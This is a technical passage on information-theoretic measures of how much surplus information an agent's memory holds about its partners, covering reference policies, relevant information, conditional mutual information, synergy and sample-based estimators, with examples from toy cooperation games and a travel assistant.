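The bound reaches zero at a shortfall of about 0.405. It rises with the number of partners. With four equally likely partners, each needing a different counter, and the same error rate of 0.123, the memory must carry at least 1.27 of the 2 bits needed to identify the partner.

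Guessing the partner from the counter the agent picks gives the same numbers, because this guess is also wrong at most 12.3% of the time. The bound therefore covers only information that shows up in the agent's choice at one moment.

### Memory as a series of bets

Yamin and colleagues require good performance in every domain and for every goal, which real agents rarely achieve. Richens and colleagues had already found that good average performance might be enough. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but when the agents did well on average, the researchers could still recover the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error.

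Nayebi proves results that need only good average performance. They rest on bets. Each bet names a sequence of actions and an event that may follow. The agent bets for or against the event, the actions are carried out, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. Let $m$ be the distance between the event's probability and one half, given everything the agent has seen, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret, meaning the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses, is

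$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For an event with probability 0.9, the best bet wins 90% of the time, and an agent that makes the wrong bet with probability $w$ wins $0.9 - 0.8w$ of the time. Its regret is therefore about $0.89w$, and a regret of 0.05 means it makes the wrong bet less than 6% of the time. If the event is a coin flip, both bets are equally good and we can learn nothing about the agent from its regret.

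The result about memory comes from comparing two histories that end with the same observation. After one, the partner will go left with probability 0.9, and after the other with probability 0.1. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it bets on "left" with the same probability $q$ each time. It therefore bets on the less likely direction with probability $1-q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second. These probabilities add up to 1 for any $q$, so the agent's average regret over the two histories is at least 0.44.

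An agent with low average regret across many pairs of histories and many bets can't merge such pairs often. If its average regret is 0.05, then for a randomly drawn pair and bet, there is at most an 11% chance that the two histories share a memory and the bet separates them this clearly. Nayebi compares the agent with the best bet given its history, so the agent isn't penalized for not knowing what it had no chance to learn. This avoids the problem at ForkWorld's first fork.

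As Nayebi stresses, theorems of this kind cannot show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. An agent has to remember its partner's colour if it faces bets on colour, but otherwise it can merge red and blue partners without any regret. So even in the same kitchen, a chef trained only to deliver soups may need different information about the same partner than a chef also trained to predict what it will see next. Any lower bound holds only for a particular set of tasks, and choosing those tasks is part of choosing the reference policy.

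Even for events the bets cover, the agent may need to know only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets. To make the agent remember the probabilities themselves, the task has to offer the same bet against alternatives with various known chances of success. A kitchen task could do this by offering a guaranteed payoff for working alone and changing it from episode to episode. The agent would then have to know whether its partner is good enough to beat each offer.

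Nayebi also proves that two agents whose regret approaches zero have the same memory up to relabelling, provided that neither keeps any distinction the bets don't require. This condition is an assumption, as it is in Wentworth's argument, because an agent with low regret can still remember more than the bets require.

### Using the bounds

Suppose the agent in the doorway example holds 0.46 bits about which partner it has. None of this is surplus, because no agent could play that well with less. Researchers can also use the bound to check probes. If a probe recovers only 0.2 bits from the same agent at the same moment, it has missed at least 0.26 bits, and a researcher who concluded from the probe that the agent knows little about its partner would be wrong.

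We can't tell from the bound which trait the agent remembers. If every partner who restocks the left counter is red and every partner who restocks the right is blue, an agent could remember the colour instead of the side and choose just as well. The researcher has to include all four combinations of colour and side before attributing the 0.46 bits to the side.

If the agent holds a full bit about its partner's side, it may still need the 0.54 bits above the bound. An agent that always chose the correct counter would need the full bit, and whether that agent is the right standard depends on the reference policy. The agent may also need to know more about its partner at another point in the task, which a bound for one doorway doesn't cover. To call any of the information surplus, a researcher needs an upper limit on what the task requires, and these theorems provide only lower limits.

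## Choosing the reference policy

Suppose an agent in the side-and-colour game has seen its partner clearly and stored both traits. Its memory holds 2 bits about the partner, whatever the game rewards. How much of that is surplus depends on the reference policy. If only matching the side earns a reward, the best policy needs 1 bit, so the colour is 1 bit of surplus. If both sides earn the same reward with every partner, the best policy needs no information about the partner, so the surplus is 2 bits.

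Now suppose colour matters occasionally. In 99% of rounds the agent earns 1 for matching the side, and in the other 1% it earns 1 for naming the partner's colour. It learns which kind of round it faces only when the round begins. A policy that earns 1 in every round requires knowledge of both traits, so the surplus is 0. A policy that uses only the side must guess the colour, and half of those guesses are wrong, so it earns 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 less per round on average. If the researcher accepts that loss, knowledge of the colour is surplus again.

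| What earns the reward | Tolerated loss per round | Bits needed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the side | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either side, with any partner | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Side in 99% of rounds, colour in 1% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Side in 99% of rounds, colour in 1% | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

The agent is the same in every row. Here we can safely subtract the bits each reference policy needs from the bits the agent holds, because its memory contains everything each policy needs.

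### What the researcher has to fix

The table covers different tasks, task frequencies and tolerated losses. If the reference policy must be exactly optimal, frequency hardly matters, because a colour that earns reward in one round in a million is just as necessary as one that earns it in half of them. Frequency matters only when the policy is allowed some loss.

The population of partners also affects how much information the reference policy needs. If nine partners in ten keep left, a policy that always goes left loses 0.1 per round, so a reference allowed to lose that much needs no information. If the two sides are equally common, a reference with the same tolerance needs 0.53 bits. The partners' behaviour matters too. In *Information-theoretic Cost of Decision-making in Joint Action*, two simulated agents move an object together through a grid. They need to take in less information the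 more they collaborate, and more when they behave antagonistically.

The researcher also has to decide what the reference policy can see. In the Locked-in kitchen, blocking the cooks' view of each other raised the number of partner classes from two to six.

A tolerance can apply to the average across partners or to each partner separately, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose one user in a hundred has a nut allergy, and an assistant that forgets the allergy fails that user every time. The average loss is 0.01, so a reference policy with an average tolerance of 0.01 can ignore allergies. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring near-optimal reward in every domain and for every goal.

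The reference's memory and computation are easy to overlook. If the reference sees only the last three observations, anything the agent remembers from earlier counts as surplus, even if it helps. A reference that can't calculate a belief from its observations may have to store all of them instead. The reference doesn't need to be optimal. Lauffer and colleagues point out that their definitions work for any rule for responding to a partner, including one that favours better actions without always choosing the best.

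### Knowing the partner or having to find out

A *clairvoyant* reference policy is given the partner's traits from the start, while a *Bayes-optimal* one has only the agent's own history. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected reward under its belief state, which is initially set by how common each kind of partner is. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that such an agent's action cannot depend directly on a hidden parameter.

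Clairvoyant and Bayes-optimal policies can require very different information. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) describes a game called Poisoned Doors. In the version with four doors, one door opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes at random between episodes. A clairvoyant policy opens the good door. The Bayes-optimal policy, which lacks that knowledge, enters the code, because picking one of the other three doors at random gives −2/3 on average. If the good door were a trait of the partner, only the clairvoyant policy would require knowledge of it.

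| Situation | Bits needed, clairvoyant | Bits needed, Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the side, before any glimpse | 1 | 0 |
| Matching the side, after one glimpse that is right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 |
| ForkWorld, first visit to the fork | 1 | 0 |
| Poisoned Doors, four doors | 1.58 | 0 |

In these cases the clairvoyant reference overstates the need, which can hide a surplus. Suppose an agent has had one such glimpse of the side and a clear view of the colour, so it holds 1.53 bits. Subtracting the clairvoyant need of 1 bit leaves a surplus of only 0.53 bits, although the whole bit about colour is useless for matching the side.

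The clairvoyant reference can also miss information that an agent needs. In the earlier game where A yielded 10 against C, an agent that was unsure of its partner had to know whether the alternative to D was C or E, but a policy chosen with the partner known did not need that distinction. The clairvoyant reference also misses the need for traits that serve as clues. Suppose four in five red partners keep left and four in five blue partners keep right. Until the agent sees which side its partner takes, its best policy is to go by colour. Colour is therefore necessary under the Bayes-optimal reference but not under the clairvoyant one. Someone who objects to agents judging partners by such clues may prefer the clairvoyant reference for this reason.

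The Bayes-optimal reference also has errors, because it relies on the researcher's estimate of the population and uses only the recorded history. If the researcher estimates that nine partners in ten keep left and the true share is half, a reference with a tolerance of 0.1 will wrongly count knowledge of which side a partner keeps to as surplus. A language model may also have learned something useful about a well-known user from its training data, which the reference could not use.

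*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the difference in reward between the two kinds of policy. With total reward scaled to at most 1, the clairvoyant policy's advantage is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the best guess at the hidden state is wrong. If that chance is 0.1% at each of ten steps, the advantage is at most 0.02. In the paper's simulated walking tasks, errors in predicting the state from observations were most persistent early on, which is when the two references would probably differ most.

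But two policies can earn similar rewards and need different amounts of information. At ForkWorld's first fork, the clairvoyant policy presses the correct control and the Bayes-optimal policy guesses. A wrong guess adds one step into the wrong arm and one step back, each with a penalty of 0.01. Ignoring discounting, guessing lowers the average reward by only 0.01, while reaching the goal earns 1. The clairvoyant policy uses a full bit of information to avoid that small loss, whereas the Bayes-optimal policy uses none.

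For measuring what an agent holds at a given moment, the Bayes-optimal reference is usually the better choice, because it solves the same problem as the agent. However, it is hard to compute, since planning with a hidden state is intractable in the worst case, as Song and colleagues note. *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (2017) describes a compromise that takes less computation, called a *hallucinating oracle*. It averages the clairvoyant policy's action values over the possible worlds, weighted by how likely each world is given the learner's information, and picks the action with the highest average. Those values assume that the truth will be known from the next step on, so this reference assigns no value to gathering information. Copying an informed expert has a related flaw because, as *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) observes, the expert never demonstrates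 the exploration that an uninformed agent needs.

Another option is to train a recurrent network on the whole population of partners. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that networks trained this way on prediction and bandit tasks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents, though their internal states matched less well. The researchers suspect that the networks keep more than they need, such as the order of a series of coin flips when only the counts matter. Such a network's behaviour can therefore serve as the standard, but not its memory, which may also contain more than the task requires.

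### The least informed policy that is good enough

Even a fully specified task can have several optimal policies that use different amounts of information about the partner. Harwood and colleagues could mostly ignore such ties because they almost never occur when transition probabilities are drawn at random, but they are common in tasks that people design.

The standard treatment comes from work on *relevant information*, the least information an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. An early version, from 2001, assumed that the agent chooses evenly among all its optimal actions. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues identify two problems with this assumption in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*.

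When several actions are optimal, a reference policy that chooses evenly among them can use more information about the partner than the task requires. Suppose half of all partners restock only the left counter and the other half restock both. An agent following this policy always goes left with the first kind of partner and goes left half the time with the second, so its choices carry 0.31 bits of information about the partner. An agent that always goes left does just as well without knowing anything about the partner.

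The other problem is that tiny payoff differences also split best-response classes. If one of a quiz show's two doors hides 100,000 and the other 99,999, the contestant still needs a full bit of information to choose optimally every time.

Both problems disappear if the reference is the least informed policy that is good enough. Let $\Theta$ be the partner's traits, $\Pi$ the set of policies allowed by the choice of observations, memory and computation, $V(\pi)$ the average reward of policy $\pi$, and $A_\pi$ what that policy does. The amount of necessary partner information at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is then

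$$N_\varepsilon = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} I(\Theta; A_\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} V(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

Polani and colleagues write the problem for a state of the world instead of a partner. They also turn the constraint into a price, minimising

$$I(S;A) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(S,A)]$$

where $S$ is the state, $A$ the action and $U$ the utility. A very large $\beta$ allows only optimal actions, and a smaller one gives up some utility to save information. Apart from a sign, this is the *rate-distortion* problem from communication theory, which asks how few bits can describe a signal with a given amount of error. The same algorithm solves both.

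We can work out the trade-off between loss and information by hand for the game in which reward depends only on the side. A policy that loses at most $\varepsilon$ per round picks the wrong side with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By Fano's inequality, its choices must carry at least $1 - h(\varepsilon)$ bits about the side. A policy that errs at random with probability $\varepsilon$ carries exactly this amount.

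| Tolerated loss per round | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The curve is steepest near zero, so a small tolerance saves a disproportionate amount of information. Polani and colleagues found a much stronger effect in a simulated colony of cells that reproduces if it reaches 100 cells. At each step, the colony can risk some cells on growth, with a 40% chance of doubling them and a 60% chance of losing them. The cells it doesn't risk are subject to decay. When half of these decay at each step, the best strategy succeeds 28% of the time and uses 4.84 bits about the colony's size. A strategy that succeeds 27% of the time uses only 1.73 bits, and one that uses almost none still succeeds 20% of the time. Reporting only how much information the best strategy needs would give a misleading picture of this task.

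When the reference policy has a tolerance, useful information can count as surplus, because "surplus" here means anything beyond what the declared standard requires. An agent that always matches its partner's side uses one bit to do so, but a reference with a tolerance of 0.1 needs only 0.53 bits. The other 0.47 bits count as surplus even though they earn the agent a tenth of a point per round.

In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani also call relevant information "valuable information" and distinguish it from Howard's *value of information* (1966), which measures how much extra reward a fact brings. In the game where colour affects the reward in 1% of rounds, knowing the colour adds 0.005 to the reward per round, but the relevant information is 1 bit. They also extend the calculation from single decisions to sequences. Their total includes information that the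 environment processes as it responds to the agent, so it doesn't directly measure what the agent must know about a partner. The calculation is also clairvoyant, because their agents could in principle see the full state. For a Bayes-optimal reference, $\Pi$ has to be limited to policies that depend on the partner only through the agent's history.

In the definition, $A_\pi$ must stand for the policy's whole plan, meaning what it would do in every kind of round, and not just the action it takes in one. In the game where colour sometimes matters, each action reveals only 1 bit, usually the side and occasionally the colour. But the policy needs information about both traits when the round begins, because which one it will need hasn't yet been revealed. Under exact optimality, the plan therefore carries 2 bits. At a tolerance of 0.005, the strict minimum is 0.998 bits, slightly below the 1 bit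 in the first table, because a policy can use slightly less information by making very rare mistakes about the side and guessing the colour slightly better than chance.

Even a whole plan may reveal less than the agent had to learn to form it. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) makes this point about choices that depend on how two unknowns relate. If the right counter depends on whether the partner's side and colour "match" under some rule, the choice carries only 1 bit, but an agent that sees the two traits one at a time must remember the first until it sees the second. The information an agent needs can also change during an interaction. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) studies how present decisions can reduce the information needed later.

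Choosing the least informed policy determines how many bits the task requires, but not always which ones. Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly naming either its partner's side or its partner's colour. It needs 1 bit, which can be either trait, so an agent that stores only one of them has no surplus. The fair approach is to compare each agent with whichever least informed policy leaves it the smallest surplus. An agent that stores both traits then has 1 bit of surplus, though the task doesn't determine which trait is the surplus one.

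### Language-model agents with open-ended tasks

A language-model assistant might arrange a user's travel over several months. Nobody can list every request the user might make, so nobody can compute an optimal policy for the assistant, let alone the least informed optimal policy.

The simplest substitute is a list of required facts, written before anyone looks at the assistant's memory. For the travel assistant, it might contain the user's home airport, passport country, budget and dietary restrictions. If researchers write the list afterwards, they can justify almost anything the memory contains. The entries also need to be narrow, because an entry like "health" would justify storing a medical history when "no nuts" is enough to order a meal. To turn an entry into bits, the researcher needs to know its possible values and how common they are. A home airport that is equally likely to be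 any of 16 airports amounts to 4 bits. The main weakness is that the list may omit something the task requires. The dates of a child's school holidays might be essential for choosing flights, but they would count as surplus if nobody listed them. Asking two people to write separate lists at least shows how much the list depends on who writes it.

A second approach is to look for the best agent under a memory limit, which uses the trade-off curve in the other direction. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) notes that the curve gives both the fewest bits needed for a certain utility and the highest utility achievable with a certain number of bits. Suppose the assistant can carry only one of 16 fixed notes from one session to the next, which is at most 4 bits. If it still scores within the tolerance, the task requires no more than 4 bits. The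 memory theorems could not provide this kind of upper limit.

However, that limit depends on the quality of the test. If the test leaves out a request, facts needed only for that request count as unnecessary. The tolerance is also measured from the best score anyone has found, which may be below the best possible, and a better agent might raise that score by using facts that seemed unnecessary before. Failing to find a good agent under a tight limit is even weaker evidence of what the task requires, because the search may have missed one, as seems to have happened with ForkWorld's recurrent agents. Limits on ordinary text are also loose, since even a 20-word note can distinguish between an enormous number of users.

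The researcher can also declare a series of references in advance. One might cover only the current booking, another all future bookings for the same user, and a third every service the assistant offers. If the user states a home airport in each request, remembering it is surplus under the first reference but may be necessary under the second, because future requests might leave it out. If the assistant remembers details of the user's divorce that are unnecessary under all three references, the case for calling them surplus is much stronger. This approach doesn't measure surplus in bits by itself, so it works best together with lists or memory limits for each reference.

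### Is the choice arbitrary?

A critic could say that all this makes surplus meaningless, because an evaluator can make the same memory look necessary or excessive. They could invent a task that rewards whatever the memory contains, and under exact optimality even an arbitrarily small reward is enough. They could also raise the tolerance until the agent needs none of that memory.

A single surplus figure means little without its reference, as the objection says, but the researcher can report how the figure changes with the reference. If colour affects the payoff in a fraction $f$ of rounds, ignoring it lowers the average payoff by $f/2$ per round. For $f = 0.01$, the researcher can report that colour is surplus for anyone willing to lose 0.005 per round. Readers can then decide whether that loss is acceptable without disputing the measurement.

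Some comparisons don't depend on the reference. Suppose one agent stores the side and the colour and another stores only the side. The first stores everything the second does, including anything the reference doesn't need, so it has at least as much surplus under every reference. The same is true whenever the second agent's memory can be computed from the first's. But if one agent stores only the side and the other only the colour, the comparison depends on the reference. The first has the larger surplus if the reference uses only the colour, and the second has the larger surplus if the reference uses only the side.

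A researcher who reports a range still has to choose its limits. Adding one reference that rewards knowledge of every trait would always reduce the lowest surplus to zero. The researcher therefore needs a reason for each reference, such as a record of the tasks the agent actually receives, and should fix the range before measuring the memory. A tolerance smaller than the error in the measured rewards makes little sense, because the researcher could not tell whether a policy met it.

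## Surplus as conditional mutual information

A reference policy treats some partners alike and others differently, which sorts them into classes. Let $Z$ be the partner's traits (written $\Theta$ above), $C(Z)$ the partner's class and $M$ the agent's memory at a chosen moment. The agent's surplus partner information is

$$I(M; Z \mid C(Z))$$

The surplus is the average number of bits the agent's memory would add for somebody who already knew the partner's class. In the side-and-colour game, the class is the side. If an agent stored both traits, somebody who knows that a partner keeps left can still learn its colour from the agent's memory, so the agent has a surplus of 1 bit.

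### Splitting what the memory holds

By the *chain rule*, the information a memory carries about two things together is what it carries about the first, plus what it adds about the second for somebody who knows the first:

$$I(M; C(Z), Z) = I(M; C(Z)) + I(M; Z \mid C(Z))$$

The traits determine the class, so listing the class next to them adds nothing, and the left side is just $I(M;Z)$. Therefore

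$$I(M;Z) = \underbrace{I(M;C(Z))}_{\text{necessary information held}} + \underbrace{I(M;Z \mid C(Z))}_{\text{surplus}}$$

Neither part can be negative. *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) lists this property and the chain rule among the basic rules of mutual information.

The agent may also lack some of what the reference policy needs. This shortfall is $H(C(Z) \mid M)$, the uncertainty about the class that remains after reading the memory. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) defines a similar quantity for agents that predict their next observation. It calls the information about that observation that is in the past but not in the memory the "predictive gap". An agent can close such a gap by storing everything, so we can't infer anything about its surplus from the absence of a shortfall.

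Surplus is zero exactly when the memory is independent of the traits within each class. In the game, this means that red and blue partners who keep left must leave the agent with the same distribution of memories. A memory that records the side with random errors still has zero surplus, but only if the errors don't depend on colour. Suppose the agent remembers the side correctly 99% of the time for red partners and 70% of the time for blue ones. Its surplus is then 0.14 bits, even though it never stored the colour, because a wrong record suggests a blue partner.

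The formula also works for a reference policy that randomises if the policy's plan replaces the class. It gives the same 0.47 bits as before for an agent that always knows the side and a reference policy with a tolerance of 0.1.

### Correlated traits

Now suppose that 90% of the partners who keep left are red and 90% of those who keep right are blue. The table compares this population with the original one, where the traits were independent.

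| Traits | Memory holds | Total bits | Necessary bits held | Surplus | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | side and colour | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | whether side and colour match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% correlated | side and colour | 1.469 | 1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 90% correlated | side only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% correlated | colour only | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

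An agent that stores both traits has a surplus of 1 bit in the first population and 0.469 bits in the second, although it stores the same facts. The surplus is lower in the second because anybody who knows the side, which the task requires, can already guess the colour with 90% accuracy, and the formula counts only what the memory adds to that guess. A partner who objects to the agent knowing its colour at all has little reason to be reassured by the lower figure, because the agent knows the colour in both populations.

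The agent that stores only colour has both a surplus and a shortfall. Its memory gives it 0.531 bits about the side, enough to choose correctly nine times in ten, and it would need another 0.469 bits to be certain. It also holds 0.469 bits about colour that the side doesn't reveal. Storing the side instead would improve its play and remove the surplus.

### Synergy

In the third row of the table, the traits are independent, and the agent remembers only whether they "match" (red with left, blue with right). Half of left-keeping partners match, and so do half of right-keeping ones, so the memory carries 0 bits about the side. It carries 0 bits about the colour for the same reason. A researcher who tested for each trait separately would wrongly conclude that the agent knows nothing about its partner.

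But the memory rules out two of the four kinds of partner, so it holds 1 bit. That bit doesn't help the agent pick a side, so all of it is surplus. Anyone who later sees which side the partner takes can combine that with the memory to work out the colour.

So conditioning on the side raises the information about colour from 0 bits to 1, whereas with correlated traits it lowered it. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explain both effects by splitting the information that two sources give about a target. *Redundant* information is available from either source, *unique* information from only one of them, and *synergistic* information only from the two together. If the target is the colour and the sources are the memory and the side, then

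$$I(M; \text{colour}) = \text{unique to } M + \text{redundant}$$

$$I(M; \text{colour} \mid \text{side}) = \text{unique to } M + \text{synergistic}$$

Conditioning removes the redundant part of the information and adds the synergistic part. With correlated traits and a full memory, the memory gives 1 bit about colour, of which 0.531 bits are redundant with the side, so conditioning leaves 0.469 bits. In the matching example, all the information is synergistic. The two effects can also cancel. Williams and Beer construct a case with half a bit of each, in which conditioning leaves the mutual information unchanged.

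It would be useful to report the unique and synergistic parts of a surplus separately, because someone who reads the memory without knowing the partner's class can use only the unique part. However, there is no agreed way to separate them. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such split can satisfy all three of these conditions: no part is negative, a version of the chain rule holds, and relabelling the variables changes nothing. The surplus itself avoids this problem because it is the sum of the two parts and doesn't depend on how they are divided. A researcher can still report the conditional and unconditional figures for colour side by side. If the conditional figure is higher, the synergistic part of the surplus must be at least as large as the difference, provided redundancy can't be negative.

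### Measuring against the history

The first formula covers only the traits that the researcher has listed. A second version compares the memory with everything that happened. Let $H$ be the interaction history (the letter also stands for entropy, but only in front of a bracket), and let $S(H)$ be the smallest summary of it that is sufficient for the reference policy. The surplus is then

$$I(M; H \mid S(H))$$

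To find $S(H)$, we can adapt a construction from *Trimming the Independent Fat* (James, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2017), which groups all outcomes that imply the same probabilities for the target to obtain a minimal sufficient statistic. Here the target is the reference policy's whole plan, so two histories belong to the same group if the policy would act identically after both, now and in every possible continuation. The summary has to be minimal because, as Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun warned, a complete copy of the data is also sufficient. Conditioning on a complete copy would make every agent's surplus zero.

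Suppose the agent gets three glimpses of its partner, each showing the correct side with probability 0.9, and then picks a side once. It never sees the colour, and the two sides are equally common. The reference policy picks the side shown in most of the glimpses.

| Memory holds | Surplus, first formula | Surplus, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| the majority side | 0 | 0 |
| the number of left sightings | 0 | 0.84 |
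| all three glimpses in order | 0 | 1.27 |

The number of left sightings determines how confident the agent should be. Three sightings on the left justify a belief in "left" of about 0.999, and two out of three justify 0.9, but the reference policy goes left in both cases. The extra precision amounts to 0.84 bits that the policy never uses. The first formula doesn't count these bits because the memory's only information about the partner is evidence about its side, which is the class.

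The order of the glimpses adds another 0.43 bits by recording which glimpse was the odd one out, which gives no information about either trait. Real agents can store a lot of such information. For example, an assistant may remember that a user was late for one call in March. That may not reveal any trait on the researcher's list, but it is still information the assistant has about the user.

How much precision is needed depends on what comes next. If the agent got two more glimpses before choosing, it would need the count, because two sightings on the right would overturn a two-to-one majority for the left but not a unanimous one. The surplus of the agent that stores only the count would then drop to zero.

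The second formula can also give the smaller figure. If an agent in the correlated population sees only its partner's colour, the Bayes-optimal reference depends on colour, so colour is part of $S(H)$ and remembering it creates no surplus. The first formula, with the side as the class, still gives 0.469 bits.

The second formula also counts remembered details of the kitchen, because the history includes everything the agent observed. The researcher can exclude these details by also conditioning on the part of the history that doesn't concern the partner. This surplus can also grow without limit if the agent keeps its whole record. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* shows that as a series of observations gets longer, the share of its information that helps predict the future shrinks towards zero.

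In the physics of memory, a close relative of this measure is "cryptic information", which *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) defines as information from the past that a memory stores but that never shows up in the future. The paper distinguishes it from "gauge information", which is unrelated to the observed pattern, such as the results of an agent's own random choices. Neither of our formulas counts gauge information, because it reveals nothing about the partner or the history.

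### Differences, ratios and superfluous information

The most obvious alternative is to subtract the bits the task requires from the bits the memory holds. For an exact reference policy, the result is the surplus minus the shortfall:

$$I(M;Z) - H(C(Z)) = I(M;Z \mid C(Z)) - H(C(Z) \mid M)$$

If the traits are independent, an agent that stores only colour holds 1 bit, and the task requires 1 bit. The difference is 0, even though the bit the agent holds is not the one the task requires. Subtraction worked in the earlier tables only because those agents held everything the reference needed.

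Subtracting what the memory holds about the class, $I(M;C(Z))$, does give the surplus, by the chain rule. It works because the traits determine the class. For two arbitrary variables $X$ and $Y$,

$$I(M;X) - I(M;Y) = I(M;X \mid Y) - I(M;Y \mid X)$$

and the last term can be large. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (2012) defines the "nonpredictive information" of a physical system as its information about the current signal minus its information about the next one. Anything the system knew about the next signal that the current signal didn't reveal would lower this figure and could hide some nonpredictive information.

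Ratios used to compare tasks are easy to misread. One such ratio is the share of an agent's information about its partner that is surplus. For an agent with a full memory, this share is 50% when the traits are independent and 32% when they are correlated. It is 100% for an agent that holds a thousandth of a bit about colour and nothing else, and it falls if an agent learns more about the side while remembering just as much about the colour. A better ratio divides the surplus by its maximum, $H(Z \mid C(Z))$, which gives the fraction of the available irrelevant information that the agent holds. This is 100% for a full memory whether or not the traits are correlated. However, it depends heavily on the list of traits, since adding traits that the agent never observes lowers it.

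Researchers in representation learning, who study how networks encode their inputs, have a measure that looks almost the same as ours. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, take an input $x$, a representation $z$ and a label $y$, and write

$$I(x;z) = I(x;z \mid y) + I(y;z)$$

Federici and colleagues call the first term on the right superfluous information and the second predictive information. If the history is the input and the memory is the representation, the first term resembles our second formula, except that they condition on the true label and we condition on a summary of the evidence. Suppose an agent stores one glimpse that is right 90% of the time. With the partner's side as the label, 0.469 of the stored bit is superfluous, though the agent can't discard any of it without playing worse. Our formula gives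 a surplus of 0 because the glimpse is the only evidence the reference policy has. Superfluous information is useful for comparing representations that predict the label equally well, as they do, but a positive value doesn't show that the agent could have stored less.

They also propose a method that needs no labels. Given two views of the same object, such as photographs from different angles, they treat whatever the views don't share as superfluous. Two sessions with the same partner could serve as the views. This would identify details specific to one session as surplus, but it would miss a surplus about colour, because the partner's colour is the same in both.

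### Estimating surplus from samples

We know all the probabilities in the small game, but for a trained agent we have only a sample of episodes, each with the partner's traits and the agent's memory. If the memory has a few discrete states, the simplest estimator counts how often each combination of traits and memory state occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) warns that such estimates can be badly biased, especially with many categories.

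The bias tends to make surplus appear where there is none. For example, a memory might have 16 equally common states unrelated to the partner. Over 100 episodes, each combination of state and side occurs about three times. That few partners will rarely divide evenly between red and blue, so the states appear to predict colour, and counting gives an average surplus of about 0.27 bits. With 1,000 episodes, the figure falls to about 0.02. Researchers can check for false positives by shuffling the traits among partners of the same class and repeating the estimate.

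Counting is infeasible for larger memories. Li and Tian (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, note that the number of possible activity patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and even 50 binary units have about $10^{15}$ patterns.

*Nearest-neighbour* estimators replace exact matches with closeness. For each episode, Mesner and Shalizi's method finds the distance to the $k$-th most similar episode, comparing memory, trait and class together. It then counts how many episodes lie within that distance when it compares only memory and class ($n_{MC}$), only trait and class ($n_{ZC}$), or only class ($n_C$). Apart from a correction for continuous data, the estimate is the average of

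$$\log_2 \frac{k\, n_C}{n_{MC}\, n_{ZC}}$$

Suppose 500 of the partners keep left and 250 of those are red, and we apply the formula to one of these red partners with $k = 7$. If the memory stores colour, the seven closest memories all belong to red partners, and the formula gives $\log_2 \frac{7 \times 500}{7 \times 250} = 1$ bit. If the memory ignores colour, the closest seven red partners are spread among about 14 memories, and the formula gives about $\log_2 \frac{7 \times 500}{14 \times 250} = 0$ bits.

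Here the error is in the opposite direction. Mesner and Shalizi prove that, for a fixed sample size, their estimate goes to zero as the conditioning variable gains dimensions, provided the added dimensions keep contributing new information. This matters most for the second formula, where $S(H)$ may be a detailed belief about many things. In that case, a low estimate is poor evidence that the surplus is low.

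*Neural* estimators train a network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of memory and trait from shuffled ones. The better the critic does this, the higher the estimate. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested several versions on data with known answers and found both underestimates and overestimates. One common estimator, InfoNCE, can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a training batch, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Another, SMILE, overestimated badly when the true value was 8 bits and the sample was large. On finite samples, the estimate for the training data keeps rising past the true value as the critic memorises individual pairs. To limit this, they stop training when the estimate for held-out data peaks.

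How many samples a neural estimator needs depends mostly on how simple the relationship between the variables is. A few hundred samples were enough to recover 4 bits when 10 hidden dimensions linked two sets of 500 variables, but around 100,000 were too few when the relationship involved all 500 dimensions. The relationship may well be simple when the surplus concerns one or two traits. Abdelaleem and colleagues also recommend splitting the sample into ever smaller parts and repeating the estimate on each. If the estimates change steadily with sample size, the researcher can extrapolate to an infinite sample. Otherwise, the researcher should report that the estimate failed.

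These neural estimators measure ordinary mutual information, so the researcher has to do the conditioning separately. The researcher can estimate $I(M;Z)$ and $I(M;C(Z))$ and subtract the second from the first, but the errors in two large numbers can exceed a small surplus. With only a few classes, it is safer to estimate the information about colour among left-keeping partners and among right-keeping partners and average the two, though each estimate then uses only part of the data. Many researchers avoid direct estimation and train probes instead.

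### Memories that keep everything

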